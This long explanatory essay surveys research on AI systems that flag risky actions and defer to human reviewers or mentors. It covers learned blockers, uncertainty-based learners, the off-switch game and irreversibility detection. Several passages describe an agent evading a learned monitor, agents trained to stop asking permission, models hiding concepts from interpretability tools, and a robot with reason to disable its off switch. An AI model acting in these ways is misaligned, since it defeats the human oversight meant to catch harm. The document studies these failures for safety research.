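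When Harriet complained about the cat in the fridge, Robbie's model rated "cat" at 0.1 and "fridge" at 0.2. Neither is dangerous by itself, but putting the cat in the fridge is harmful. Harriet's correction gives every command that mentions the cat a score of 1.0, so Robbie will now also ask before feeding the cat.

To produce the training data, crowdworkers would each read one or two examples for each of five levels of criticality, then write one household command per level. To set the threshold, several people would vote on whether they want the robot to ask permission for a given action, with the majority deciding. The threshold would be the highest score that leaves 95% of the "permission required" actions above it. Spielberg and Azaria left building the model to later work, so their paper contains no measurements of its performance.

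The procedure sets the miss rate at 5%, but only for actions like those in the labelled set. Even for these, the figure is approximate. If the set contains 100 "permission required" actions, the true miss rate on new actions of the same kind could easily be between 2% and 10%. Spielberg and Azaria also allow designers to set the threshold on the data that trained the model. This makes the 5% figure too optimistic, since models usually score their own training examples more accurately than new ones. A larger, separate sample would solve both problems.

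It would not help with actions unlike any in the sample. Suppose a fifth of the dangerous actions a robot considers are of a new kind, and the model misses 60% of these and 5% of the rest. The overall miss rate is then 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 60% = 16%, and no one could detect this from the labelled data.

The sample also provides little information about false alarms in actual use, because it contains equal numbers of actions at each level of criticality, whereas nearly everything a household robot does is harmless. A flagger that is usually right when it flags an action in this sample could still raise mostly false alarms in a kitchen.

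### Four and a half hours of human labels

Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, tested whether a model could learn a person's decisions about what to block. They used reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards by trial and error, and so normally has to cause a disaster before it learns to avoid one. A person watched every frame of a slowed-down Atari game for four and a half hours. Whenever the agent was about to cause what the researchers had defined as a catastrophe, the person replaced its move with a safe one. A neural network called the Blocker learned to imitate these decisions, then took over for 12 to 24 hours at normal speed. To avoid missing catastrophes, the researchers recommend starting with a very low blocking threshold, which blocks many harmless moves, and raising it until the agent can learn the game.

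They chose catastrophes that a last-moment move could prevent. In Pong, the agent must not move its paddle close to the bottom of the screen. In Space Invaders, it must not shoot its own barriers, and in Road Runner it must not lose a life on the first level. Without oversight, the agents caused more than ten thousand catastrophes in each game. With the Blocker, they caused none in Pong or Space Invaders. In Road Runner, deaths fell from one in every 200 frames to one in every 10,000.

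In Road Runner, an agent can score more by dying at the right moment and replaying part of the first level than by going on to the second. The first Blocker for the game prevented the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent discovered that it could run along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the Coyote to kill it. This position looked unlike those in the training data, and the Blocker did not block these deaths. The death rate rose almost to its level without oversight. Nobody had designed the agent to deceive the Blocker, but a reward for dying and many attempts were enough for it to find this gap.

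Careless labelling caused part of the problem. After the researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the 20,000 labelled frames and retrained the Blocker, deaths fell by a factor of 20. In Pong, where the forbidden zone is easy to see, the Blocker also stopped an agent that had already learned to seek it out. A learned flagger can therefore stop an agent that works against it, at least when the danger always looks the same.

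Saunders and colleagues also estimated what such labels cost. The time a person needs is the time per label, multiplied by the number of observations per catastrophe and by the number of catastrophes the Blocker must see. For Pong this was

0.8 seconds × 166 × 120 ≈ 4.4 hours.

The middle figure was low because an untrained agent makes mistakes constantly. Once the agent had learned to avoid the zone, it attempted a catastrophe only about once in 100,000 observations. Labelling would have taken about 110 days of nonstop work if it had started with an agent that careful. For Montezuma's Revenge, a game with ledges in many rooms, the estimate was at least a year.

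By the same formula, if one in 10,000 of a coding agent's actions is dangerous and a person needs ten seconds to judge each action, collecting 120 dangerous examples takes about 3,300 hours, or nearly two years of full-time work. Those 120 examples would be enough only if the danger were as simple as the one in Pong. The better an agent behaves, the longer it takes to collect labelled examples of its mistakes, which is why Saunders and colleagues suggest using agents that seek out catastrophes early on.

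*Efficiently Combining Human Demonstrations and Interventions for Safe Training of Autonomous Systems* (2018) describes a method by Hilleli and El-Yaniv in which a classifier learns to detect unsafe states and then hands control to a policy learned from human demonstrations. In robotics, according to *UniIntervene++* (2026), HG-DAgger lets the supervisor decide when to take over, while ThriftyDAgger decides based on how novel and how risky the situation is. UniIntervene++ trains a second agent to choose when to intervene, what to do instead and when to return control, with human takeover as a backstop. The paper notes that earlier systems generally left the monitoring and timing to the operator. Much of the human labour that Saunders and colleagues hoped to remove has therefore remained.

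### Is judging harm as hard as aligning the system?

Spielberg and Azaria replied to this objection that a flagger may err towards caution, so it needs only a coarse sense of danger. The robot-arm tests in *Refuses When Asked, Complies When Acting* offer some support. The harms were common knowledge, so ignorance could not explain why a model followed the instruction, and models refused when the researchers simply asked them about the same task. *Refuses When Asked, Complies When Acting* proposes asking the model that question before the arm moves. If a model can recognise a harm that it doesn't avoid when acting, then judging harm is easier than behaving safely, at least for harms this obvious.

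A coarse sense of danger fails when the flagger receives the same input for a harmful action and a harmless one. The criticality model receives only the text of a command. *Are there alternative to solving value transfer and extrapolation?* gives the example of a robot asking "Shall I move six cm to the right?" The question is usually pointless, but it is vital if a cat is trapped between the robot and the wall. To protect the cat, a flagger given only the command would have to flag every small movement, and the owner would have to answer a question each time. More labels would not help, because the correct label depends on information the flagger doesn't have.

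The flagger therefore also needs information about the situation. *Subtle Risks, Critical Failures* (2025), which tests the physical safety of language models that control robots, gives the model a description of the starting conditions along with each command. It has a separate category for commands that are safe in themselves but risky in those conditions. Its prompt also lists warning signs, such as a lit stove with flammable objects nearby or a knife in the robot's hand next to a person. But a flagger that must work out which facts about the room matter for a given command needs far more understanding than one that looks for the word "detergent", which brings back much of the original objection.

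Excess caution can also make a scheme less safe. A single false alarm only means an extra question, but hundreds can tire the reviewer, who then misses more dangerous actions. Suppose one flagger misses 1% of dangerous actions and raises 200 flags a day, while another misses 10% and raises only 20. If the reviewer of 200 flags catches 30% of the dangerous actions among them, the first scheme stops 0.99 × 0.3, or about 30%, of all dangerous actions. If the reviewer of 20 flags catches 90%, the second stops 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%.

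It also assumes that no process selects actions for their ability to avoid a flag. The Road Runner agent violated that assumption through trial and error alone. A flagger that detects detergent by name is adequate for a robot with no reason to avoid the word, but would miss the same bottle if an agent called it "the blue liquid".

### Plans that nobody has tried

Labels are hardest to obtain for the most dangerous plans, because nobody can safely carry them out to see what happens. Paul Christiano, then at the Alignment Research Center, and Gabriel Alfour of the AI company Conjecture discussed this problem in a written exchange in December 2022. Christiano described a model in which a planner and a supervisor learn from the same data. The planner learns to propose plans that people rate highly, and the supervisor learns to answer questions about what a plan would do. For example, the supervisor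 might predict that turning on a machine has a 30% chance of cooling the room and a 70% chance of making no difference. People use the supervisor's answers to rate the plans, and they rate those answers by questioning the supervisor and comparing alternatives.

Alfour asked why the supervisor would be well calibrated about risky plans. Christiano answered that if it were systematically overconfident or underconfident, training would adjust its confidence to reduce its error. The supervisor only needs to be at least as accurate as the planner's implicit beliefs. Because the supervisor and planner share their internal workings, training can always find a way for the supervisor to report those beliefs.

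Alfour also imagined a supervisor that is good at judging plans up to a day ahead. The planner gains the ability to plan years ahead and proposes something disastrous, and the supervisor and the people approve it. Christiano asked how the planner had gained this ability and argued that the same mechanism should improve the supervisor too. He granted that no AI system, aligned or not, will have practical experience with world-destroying plans, but he did not think this alone explained why one part of the model would understand them and the other would not.

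Christiano's argument that training corrects poor calibration is weaker for rare plans, because training corrects an error in proportion to how much it adds to the average loss. Suppose ten of a million training plans are dangerous, and the supervisor gives each a 1% chance of harm when the true chance is 50%. If the loss is the squared error in the probability, this mistake adds 0.49² × 10/1,000,000, or about 0.0000024, to the average, and it would add nothing if the data contained no dangerous plans. An error of one percentage point on every plan would add 0.0001, about 40 times as much. Removing this trivial error would therefore reduce the average loss far more than removing the potentially fatal one.

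This doesn't undermine his argument that the supervisor improves along with the planner, because that argument relies on shared understanding rather than on examples. The argument makes it plausible that the supervisor would rank a catastrophic plan as riskier than an ordinary one. But it gives little reason to trust the number the supervisor assigns to that risk, because nobody has observed any outcomes to check it against.

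Christiano himself listed inadequate human evaluation as one of the two main ways the scheme could fail. If the people who rate the answers always overlook a certain kind of harm, the supervisor can learn to overlook it too, and its probabilities will still match their verdicts.

### How penalties teach an agent not to ask

In the Atari experiments, the agent lost points whenever the person or the Blocker stopped it. The penalty was meant to teach the agent to stop attempting catastrophes, and it mostly did, though the Pong agent still attempted one about once in every hundred games. Saunders and colleagues found that the agent periodically forgot what it had learned about the forbidden zone as it continued to train. *UniIntervene++* describes a later method, RLIF, that also treats the start of a human intervention as a negative reward. In these schemes, a person or a separate system decides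 when to intervene, so the agent cannot avoid the penalty by failing to flag a risk.

An agent that raises its own flags can. Suppose training deducts k points for each question and D points for each harm that the trainers notice, and they notice a share q of all harms. Asking then pays only when pqD > k, or

p > k/(qD).

With k = 2 and D = 200, an agent whose trainers notice every harm learns to ask when the risk exceeds 1%, which is the right threshold for these values. If they notice one harm in ten, it learns to ask only above 10%, and if they notice one in a hundred, it learns never to ask. The agent's estimates of harm may still be perfectly accurate. It has only learned in training that asking isn't worthwhile at those levels of risk.

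Penalising the agent only when the reviewer refuses an action, on the grounds that the action was presumably a bad idea, would discourage correct flags. A competent reviewer refuses mainly the actions that deserved a flag, so the agent loses points for flagging those and none for flagging needlessly. An agent trained this way could learn to ask before reading a file but delete a branch without asking.

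Instructions can create a similar pressure without any training. In the robot-arm tests, the system prompt told the model to "work toward the user's goal" and that "a scorer judges success". It included an option to give up, but described it as for goals that "cannot be achieved". A model that followed this wording literally could not give up on a task just because it was dangerous.

Developers can protect a flagger by training it separately from the agent, so that it isn't penalized for interruptions. The Blocker learned only from the person's decisions, not from the agent's score. The agent still has an incentive to get past the flagger, because it gains from anything the flagger misses.

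Alfour raised a related concern about interpretability tools. If developers train a model against a tool that detects unwanted concepts inside it, the model may learn to represent those concepts in a form the tool cannot detect. Christiano agreed that this could happen, but thought developers could easily test for it in advance and probably would not train models this way. A comparable test for flags would present the agent with the same dangerous actions at intervals during training and check that it still flags them. Such a test can include only dangers that somebody already knows about. For example, nobody would have thought to include the top right-hand corner of the screen before the Road Runner agent went there.

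## Risk flags from the system's uncertainty

The corner of the screen where the Road Runner agent died looked unlike anything in the Blocker's training data. A flagger that detected this difference could have stopped and asked a person without having learned that the corner was deadly. Several theories of learning build on this idea. In them, the system asks when it is uncertain what will happen, what the person wants, or what the person would do in its place, and it has no detector of danger.

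### Predict accurately or say "I don't know"

*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) defines a learner that starts with a set of hypotheses, one of which is true. It receives inputs one at a time, possibly in an order chosen to make it fail. For each input it must either predict the output to within ε or return "I don't know", and it sees the right answer only when it declines to predict. A single inaccurate prediction makes the run a failure. The learner meets the definition if the probability of failure is at most δ and the number of "I don't know" responses stays below a fixed bound, however long the run lasts.

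In one example, a bar owner wants to predict fights. One patron, the instigator, starts a fight whenever he is there, unless another patron, the peacemaker, is there to prevent it. With ten patrons, there are 90 hypotheses about who is who. When a group comes in, the owner checks what each remaining hypothesis predicts. If the predictions all match, the prediction is safe. If they differ, the owner says "I don't know", watches what happens and crosses out every hypothesis that was wrong. Each "I don't know" eliminates at least one hypothesis, so the owner says it at most 89 times. An owner who instead memorised the outcome for every possible group could have to say it 1,024 times.

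Nothing in the owner's method represents fights as bad, so it would work just as well for predicting singalongs. The warning comes from disagreement among the explanations that still fit the evidence.

A learner that may never make an error can need many more questions. *Online Learning with Abstention* (2017) relates this kind of learning to a setting where an error has infinite cost and a question a finite one. Under the cost rule, L is then infinite, so the threshold c/L is zero and the learner must ask unless it is certain. *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions* (Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum, 2010) studies what a learner gains if it may make a few mistakes. In the bar example, permitting one mistake cuts the maximum from 89 questions to about a dozen. The owner can then follow the majority prediction whenever only a few hypotheses predict otherwise, because a wrong guess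 leaves only those few to sort out.

For some rules, the difference is far larger. Suppose deleting a branch is safe only if certain conditions all hold, and the agent has to work out which of 40 candidate conditions matter. Li and colleagues note that a learner that guesses "not safe" when unsure can learn such a rule with at most 41 mistakes. A learner that isn't allowed any mistakes can need on the order of 2^20 questions, or about a million.

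Random outcomes also raise the price. To learn the bias of a coin to within ε, with a failure probability of at most δ, their method needs

(1/2ε²) ln(2/δ)

observations. For an accuracy of one percentage point and a 5% chance of failure, that is about 18,400 tosses of a single coin.

jessicat (2016), in *Reliable prediction*, a wiki entry on AI alignment, describes the same learner with 100 experts in place of the hypotheses. It answers when all the experts with a good record roughly agree, and otherwise asks a person. The entry adds that such guarantees are hard to prove for anything more complicated than a small set of experts or a class of linear predictors. A language model is far more complicated than either.

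### Lava that the designer never thought of

The hypotheses can also concern the goal. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an imaginary engineer, Alice, who wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She writes a reward function, a formula that scores the robot's behaviour, thinking only of maps with dirt and grass. The robot then meets lava. Alice did not consider lava, so its score is arbitrary, and the robot may drive into it if it follows the formula literally.

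Their alternative is to treat the formula as evidence of what Alice wants on the maps she was thinking of. They assume that she is more likely to write a formula if it leads to good behaviour there:

P(written reward | true reward, training maps) ∝ exp(β × V)

Here V measures how well the resulting behaviour scores on the training maps under the true reward, and β measures how competent a designer the robot assumes Alice to be. The training maps have no lava, so Alice's formula would suit them equally well whether the true reward for touching lava was −100, 0 or +100. The robot therefore learns a good deal about grass but remains as unsure about lava as it was at the start.

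Even with this uncertainty, the system drives through the lava if it considers the three rewards equally likely and averages them, because the average is zero. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have it score each route by the worst reward among a sample of those it still considers possible. If the sample includes −100, the system goes around the lava.

They tested this on simulated maps where 5% of the squares were lava, after a training map that had none. The robot reliably avoided the lava when its sensors labelled each type of terrain. It also avoided lava when it received only raw sensor readings, with no label for lava. It did worse when Alice's formula relied on a classifier that knew only dirt, grass and targets. This case was harder because the robot had to explain behaviour based on the classifier's labels using rewards that were weighted sums of the raw readings.

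The robot would avoid an unexpected pot of gold for the same reason it avoids lava. It could tell the two apart by asking Alice, but the experiments didn't include questions. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) builds on the same inference and adds questions to the designer. The method also requires the robot to consider something close to the true reward. If the robot describes terrain only by colour values, and its reward can only be a weighted sum of those values, perhaps no reward it can represent would make it avoid lava.

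### What a question is worth

Averaging the possible rewards makes the uncertainty irrelevant only if the robot cannot learn more. If it can ask a person, the uncertainty gives asking a value, which *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) calculates. In the game, a robot can carry out an action at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for a person to allow it or switch the robot off. The robot's objective is to do what is best for the person, but it is unsure whether the action is good. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) explicitly states the game's other assumption, that the person does know.

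Suppose the action is worth +10 with a probability of 0.9 and −100 with a probability of 0.1. The three options then have these expected values:

- act: 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1
- do nothing: 0
- defer to a perfect judge: 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9

The best the robot can do alone is 0, so deferring gains it 9. For a perfect judge and an action of unknown value U, the general formula is

value of deferring = min{ E[U | U > 0] · P(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] · P(U < 0) }.

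Without a judge, the robot in this example would either never act and forgo a benefit of 9, or always act and do harm of 10. It would choose the smaller loss, so the judge saves it 9. The next table varies the probability of harm and keeps the payoffs at +10 and −100.

| Chance of harm | Act | Better of acting and doing nothing | Defer | Value of deferring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | −100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
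| 99% | −98.9 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 50% | −45 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 10% | −1 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| 1% | 8.9 | 8.9 | 9.9 | 1 |
| 0.1% | 9.89 | 9.89 | 9.99 | 0.1 |
| 0% | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

The value of deferring falls to zero as the robot becomes certain of either harm or safety. If asking a question carries a penalty of 0.5, it is worthwhile when the chance of harm is between 0.5% and 95%. The lower limit is again c/L, here 0.5/100. Above the upper limit, the robot should drop the action without asking.

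Whether the robot asks depends on how likely it thinks harm is. Suppose it puts the chance of harm at 0.1% when it is really 10%. It then values the question at 0.1, acts alone, and gets −1 on average instead of the 8.5 it would have got by asking, after the deduction for the question. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that an overconfident agent will be hard to correct, and *KnowRL* (Kale and Dhami, 2025) cites earlier research in which even the best language models misjudged their own competence in more than one in five cases. Making the robot doubt everything would not solve this, because a robot with no idea what the person wants cannot tell which action to propose. Its uncertainty has to be calibrated to the evidence it has, and in the simulations in *The Off-Switch Game*, the robot was most useful when the two matched.

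As under the cost rule, the case for deferring is weaker when the person can make mistakes. If the person decides wrongly 10% of the time, deferring on the action with a 10% risk is still worth 7.1. For an action with a 1% risk, deferring is worth 8.81 and acting alone is worth 8.9, so the robot should not ask. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example that a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. That is sensible for the car, but an overconfident robot would use the same calculation to overrule a competent adult.

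The game also makes the person the robot's only source of information. The paper acknowledges that a robot with other sources might have a reason to disable the switch, investigate on its own and then decide.

### Learning from a mentor when mistakes are permanent

The off-switch game covers one decision. An agent that makes many decisions also has to learn how the world works, and trial and error is a bad way to learn if some mistakes are permanent. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, illustrates the problem with an agent that has two actions. One earns a reward of 1 at every step, and the other leads to a trap, a state with no reward and no way out. In another possible world, the two actions are swapped. An agent that doesn't know which world it is in can find out only by risking the trap, so no algorithm does well in both.

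Kosoy therefore lets the agent hand any decision to an advisor, or mentor, who acts in its place. The agent begins with a finite list of hypotheses, each describing both how the world responds to actions and how the mentor behaves. From time to time it picks one at random, weighted by probability, and plans as if that hypothesis were true. Before each action, it checks whether any hypothesis still on the list implies that the mentor would never take that action in that situation. If one does, the agent delegates. It then updates the probabilities based on what the mentor does, and discards any hypothesis whose probability falls below a small cut-off.

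The bound on the agent's total loss, compared with the best possible policy, grows as the ¾ power of how far ahead it plans, and the number of delegations grows as the ¼ power. If the agent plans 10,000 times further ahead, the bound grows 1,000-fold and the number of delegations tenfold, so both shrink per decision. As in the bar example, delegations become rarer because the agent learns something from each one about which hypothesis is true, and there is only so much to learn.

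The mentor must be what Kosoy calls sane, which means never entering a trap and taking the best long-term action with at least some small probability. The agent can approach the best possible performance even if the mentor is usually mediocre. However, the cut-off may lead the agent to discard the true hypothesis. With ten hypotheses and a cut-off of 0.1%, the chance of this is at most 0.9%. The analysis also requires finite numbers of hypotheses, states and actions.

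Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an agent whose list of world-models can be infinite and can include every world that a program can simulate within given limits on time and memory. The agent keeps the most probable models until their combined probability reaches a threshold β, such as 95%. It then chooses the plan with the highest worst-case value across those models. To decide whether to ask the mentor, it draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random from its beliefs and calculates the value the mentor would achieve. It defers if this value exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random positive margin, or if its own worst-case value is zero.

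Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that its probability of asking falls to zero. They also prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never cause an event that has not happened before, as long as a program can recognise the event within the agent's limits on computation.

The proof shows how this works for a danger nobody has described. Suppose nobody has ever deleted a company's only backup. The agent's list of world models contains the true model and a copy that is identical except that all reward stops permanently once someone deletes that backup. Until someone does, both models fit every observation equally well, so no evidence can lower the copy's probability relative to the true model's. If β is high enough, the copy is among the models the agent considers, and the worst-case value of deleting the backup is zero. The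 agent then chooses another plan or asks.

The probability that it breaks the precedent is at most

(1 − β)/(κw),

where w is the probability the agent initially gives the true model, and κ is the copy's initial probability divided by w. If w is 10% and κ is 1%, β must be 99.999% to keep the risk below 1%. At 95%, the formula gives a number above one and so guarantees nothing.

Cohen and Hutter's only assumption about the mentor is that the agent's list of possible mentors includes the real one. But the theorem allows the mentor to cause the event, and it stops applying once the event has happened. If the mentor once erased a production database, for example, the theorem no longer covers the agent doing the same. The main practical obstacle is that nobody can compute the agent's beliefs over so many models. The bound on breaking a precedent covers the agent's whole lifetime, but the results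 about matching the mentor and asking less often hold only in the limit, with no bound on how long convergence takes.

In both theories the mentor chooses the action, while a reviewer only approves or refuses one. Cohen and Hutter point out that a person may fail to recognise a disastrous sequence of actions, even one too complicated for that person ever to carry out by accident. Asking "What would you do here?" may therefore be safer than asking "May I do this?", although it takes more of the person's time.

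### A million chances of catastrophe

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) describes an agent that can ask a mentor for help and doesn't use probabilities over world-models. At each step, the agent sees an input and either acts or asks the mentor, who demonstrates the right action. The payoff of an action is its probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, provided none has happened yet. The agent's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe is the product of these payoffs. If each step is 99.9% safe, the agent has only a 37% chance of avoiding catastrophe over 1,000 steps, and almost no chance over 10,000. A low average error rate, the usual aim in this kind of learning, is therefore not enough.

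The agent's regret is the mentor's product minus its own. Plaut and colleagues want both the regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks to approach zero as the number of steps T grows. The agent has to learn everything from the mentor's answers because it never observes the payoffs. In reality, one can see whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was.

It can do so only if an answer about one input says something about others. Plaut and colleagues call this assumption local generalization. If m(x) is the mentor's action for input x, and μ(x, a) is the payoff of action a there, then for any two inputs x and x′

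|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ K · distance(x, x′),

where K is a constant. Suppose K is 1 and the two inputs are 0.01 apart. Copying what the mentor did in one of them then changes the chance of avoiding catastrophe in the other by at most one percentage point.

Even with this assumption, the general result is that for any agent that asks the mentor on a vanishing share of steps, there are situations in which its regret approaches 1. In those situations, the agent almost certainly fails to avoid a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly have avoided.

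The proof divides the possible inputs, numbers from 0 to 1, into many equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe, and the other carries a small risk that peaks in the middle and falls to zero at the boundaries. The safe action can therefore switch from one section to the next without violating local generalization, so an answer in one section doesn't reveal which action is safe in its neighbours. With a million steps, 10,000 sections, 1,000 questions and K = 1, at least 9,000 sections never get a question. The agent can only guess in those sections, so it is wrong about half the time. Each mistake has at most a 1 in 20,000 chance of causing catastrophe, and the average is 1 in 40,000. But the agent makes about 450,000 mistakes, so its chance of avoiding catastrophe is roughly 1 in 77,000.

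The argument works only if the number of sections is between the number of questions the agent asks and the number of steps. With fewer sections than questions, the agent could ask in every section. Mistakes would do so little harm if there were as many sections as steps that the agent would survive at least 60% of the time. A suitable number always exists if the agent asks on a vanishing share of steps.

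In this construction the mentor's behaviour follows no pattern. Plaut and colleagues show that the agent can succeed if there is one to learn. Their algorithm has two parts:

1. It keeps a weight for each candidate policy, meaning each possible rule for choosing actions. At random moments it asks the mentor and lowers the weight of every policy that would have done something else. Otherwise it picks a policy at random, in proportion to the weights, and considers the action that policy proposes.
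2. Before acting, it looks for the most similar input on record for which it asked the mentor and the mentor took that same action. If even this input is further away than a set distance, it asks.

The weights keep the number of mistakes low, and the distance check limits the harm from each one, because local generalization limits how much harm the agent can do by copying the mentor's action from a nearby case. An agent about to delete a branch would find the most similar case in which the mentor deleted one, and would ask the mentor for help if that case was too different.

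The guarantee requires the mentor's policy to belong to a class that the agent knows and that is simple in one of two senses. The first is that the class has a finite VC dimension. This is the largest number of inputs that its policies can sort into "act" and "don't act" in every possible way. Spending limits have a VC dimension of 1, because no limit can block a purchase and allow a more expensive one. If only the VC dimension is finite, the inputs must also be spread out rather than concentrated on a few points of an adversary's choosing. The second is that the class has a finite Littlestone dimension, which limits the mistakes an adversary can force on the best learner. The inputs can then come in any order. Spending limits on a continuous scale don't meet this stricter condition, because an adversary can keep choosing amounts in the gap where the agent is unsure.

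The number of questions is also a problem because it grows as T to the power (4n + 1)/(4n + 2), where T is the number of steps and n is the number of features describing an input. Leaving out constants and logarithms, a million steps require about 100,000 questions with one feature and about 720,000 with ten.

### Heaven or hell

In that model, the agent's only aim is to avoid catastrophe. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) adds rewards and lets actions have lasting effects. It illustrates the basic difficulty with a choice between two unexplored actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. Some earlier work compares the agent with a better policy only from the states the agent has reached. An agent stuck with low reward forever succeeds by that standard, because every action it can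 still take is equally good. In the 2025 paper, the agent and the mentor start from the same state and each follows its own path, so an agent stuck with low reward is compared with a mentor receiving high reward.

The proof has three steps. The first takes a standard algorithm that predicts the mentor's action and then receives the right answer every time, and shows that it still makes few errors if it receives answers only at random moments. The second adds the rule of asking in unfamiliar situations, which limits the harm from the remaining errors, as in the 2024 paper. The third shows that any algorithm with a strong enough guarantee against catastrophe also earns nearly as much reward as the mentor. The shortfall over T steps is at most T + 1 times the bound on the total risk the agent adds. If that bound is 0.001 over a million steps, the shortfall is at most about 1,000, out of a maximum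 reward of a million.

Unlike Kosoy's result, this one allows infinitely many states, which is more realistic because an agent rarely meets exactly the same situation twice. The number of questions falls slightly, to about 530,000 in a million steps with ten features. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm is not ready for practical use. They suggest that an initial set of recorded examples could greatly reduce the questions, since their agent starts with no knowledge. An agent built on a language model starts with a lot of knowledge, but the theorem doesn't cover how to use it.

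### Where uncertainty and danger come apart

These methods detect when something is unfamiliar, but most unfamiliar things are harmless. Suppose a coding agent takes 10,000 actions, of which 10 are dangerous, and 2,000 are new to it, including 6 of the dangerous ones. If it flags every new action, only 0.3% of its flags are justified, and its miss rate is 40%. New actions here are three times as likely to be dangerous as the average action, so novelty is informative, but a reviewer would have to read 2,000 flags to stop six dangerous actions.

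The four dangerous actions it misses are familiar to the agent. An agent may have deleted old branches hundreds of times and know that 2% of such deletions destroy somebody's work. It isn't uncertain about the risk, so a rule based on uncertainty raises no flag. Similarly, the learner in the coin example from *Knows What It Knows* stops saying "I don't know" once it has pinned down the probability of heads, even if heads means disaster. The agent should therefore ask if it cannot estimate the risk or if its estimate exceeds c/L.

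Asking the mentor closes part of this gap, because a careful mentor avoids familiar dangers too and the agent learns to do the same. But the agent then learns what is dangerous from the mentor's behaviour. If the mentor habitually deletes branches without checking, the agent will copy the habit, and its regret will be zero.

A system can also be certain and wrong. The guarantee for the bar owner holds only if one of the 90 hypotheses is true. Suppose that fights break out whenever Ann and Bob are both present, which none of the hypotheses allows for. The owner says "I don't know" about four groups and learns that Ann and Bob fought, Ann and Carl did not, Bob and Dan did not, and Ann, Bob and Carl did. The only hypothesis that fits all four outcomes is that Bob is the instigator and Dan the peacemaker. The owner never says "I don't know" again, and confidently predicts a quiet evening for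 Ann, Bob and Dan, even though a fight will break out.

A longer list of hypotheses is less likely to leave out the truth. Cohen and Hutter's list is so long that it almost certainly contains the truth, but nobody can compute with it. Kosoy's list is short enough to compute with but might easily leave the truth out. Using many models and watching for disagreement, as with jessicat's 100 experts, has a similar weakness in practice, because models that all learned from the same data may make the same mistake.

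The distance check that Plaut and colleagues use needs a measure of similarity, though not a list of possible worlds. In an example from their 2025 paper, spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm on an X-ray usually carry about the same risk of cancer. If the risk jumps at 3 mm, a measure based on size alone would treat a dangerous spot as familiar. Plaut and colleagues reply that a better encoding would represent the two spots as different. They add that the agent needs only to detect unfamiliar situations, which they consider easier than building the whole encoding. But their proof assumes perfect detection, which they acknowledge is still an open problem.

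A coding agent's command to reset a test database may differ by a single word from the one that erases the production database. Suppose the mentor resets the test database without hesitation, but erasing the production database would raise the chance of catastrophe by 90 percentage points. With K = 1, local generalization requires the encoding to put the two situations at least 0.9 apart, however similar the commands look. Such an encoding already contains the knowledge that erasing production databases is dangerous.

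## Risk flags from irreversibility, inner conflict and general knowledge

A team may empty its test database every morning and refill it by noon, but a production database without a backup is lost permanently once someone erases it. An agent with a long enough record of events could notice this difference even if nobody had told it that the production database mattered.

### Learning from the order of events

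*There Is No Turning Back* (Grinsztajn and colleagues, 2021) builds a training method on this idea. An action is reversible to the extent that the agent can later return to its earlier state. Measuring this directly would require searching for a way back after every action, so the method instead trains a neural network to predict which of two moments from the same run came first. The network can learn that a vase is whole before it is broken, but it can only guess whether a door was open or closed first, since doors can go from either state to the other. If the network can reliably tell the order, something irreversible probably happened in between. The training needs no human labels because the recording already shows the order.

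Suppose an agent's records contain 1,000 pairs of moments in which a file has its original content at one moment and edited content at the other. The original content comes later in 450 of them. In another 1,000 pairs, a branch exists at only one of the two moments, and it is the later one in 10 pairs. The estimated chance of a return is therefore 45% for the file's original content and 1% for a deleted branch. If the agent treats a change as irreversible when that chance is below 10%, it edits files freely but treats deleting a branch as irreversible. In the experiments, the agent then picks a different action, whereas under an escalation scheme it would ask a person.

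The method worked in small simulated worlds. In one, walking on grass spoils it, and the agent learned to reach its goal without stepping on the grass. Another agent learned to keep a pole balanced without being rewarded for it. The method also helped with Sokoban, a puzzle that becomes unsolvable if the player pushes a crate into the wrong corner.

However, an agent's habits can look like irreversibility. A coding agent may always run the tests after editing a file, even though it could run them first. The method can also miss reversals that take a long time. *Learning to Undo* (2025) criticises it for comparing only moments within a fixed window of time and for using one threshold everywhere. With a ten-minute window, deleting a branch would look permanent even if the nightly backup could restore it. *Learning to Undo* instead keeps a running estimate of how often the agent gets back within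 a chosen number of steps, and adds a mechanism that returns the agent to an earlier state. That mechanism suits simulators and version control, but it cannot undo actions such as sending an email.

*When to Ask for Help* (2022) presents PAINT, a method that trains a classifier to recognise irreversible states. A robot that appears to be in one asks a person for help, which saves it hours of useless practice after it has knocked an object out of reach. To protect a branch from being deleted, the classifier would have to classify the resulting state before the deletion happens.

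Irreversibility is different from harm. Paying employees is hard to reverse but usually right. Switching off a hospital's booking system for an hour is easy to reverse, but the Missed appointments it causes are not. Whether the shutdown counts as reversible depends on whether the description of the state includes the patients or only the software. If the description includes the date and time, every action is irreversible, because no state ever returns. Someone therefore has to choose which differences between states matter.

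### Keeping other goals within reach

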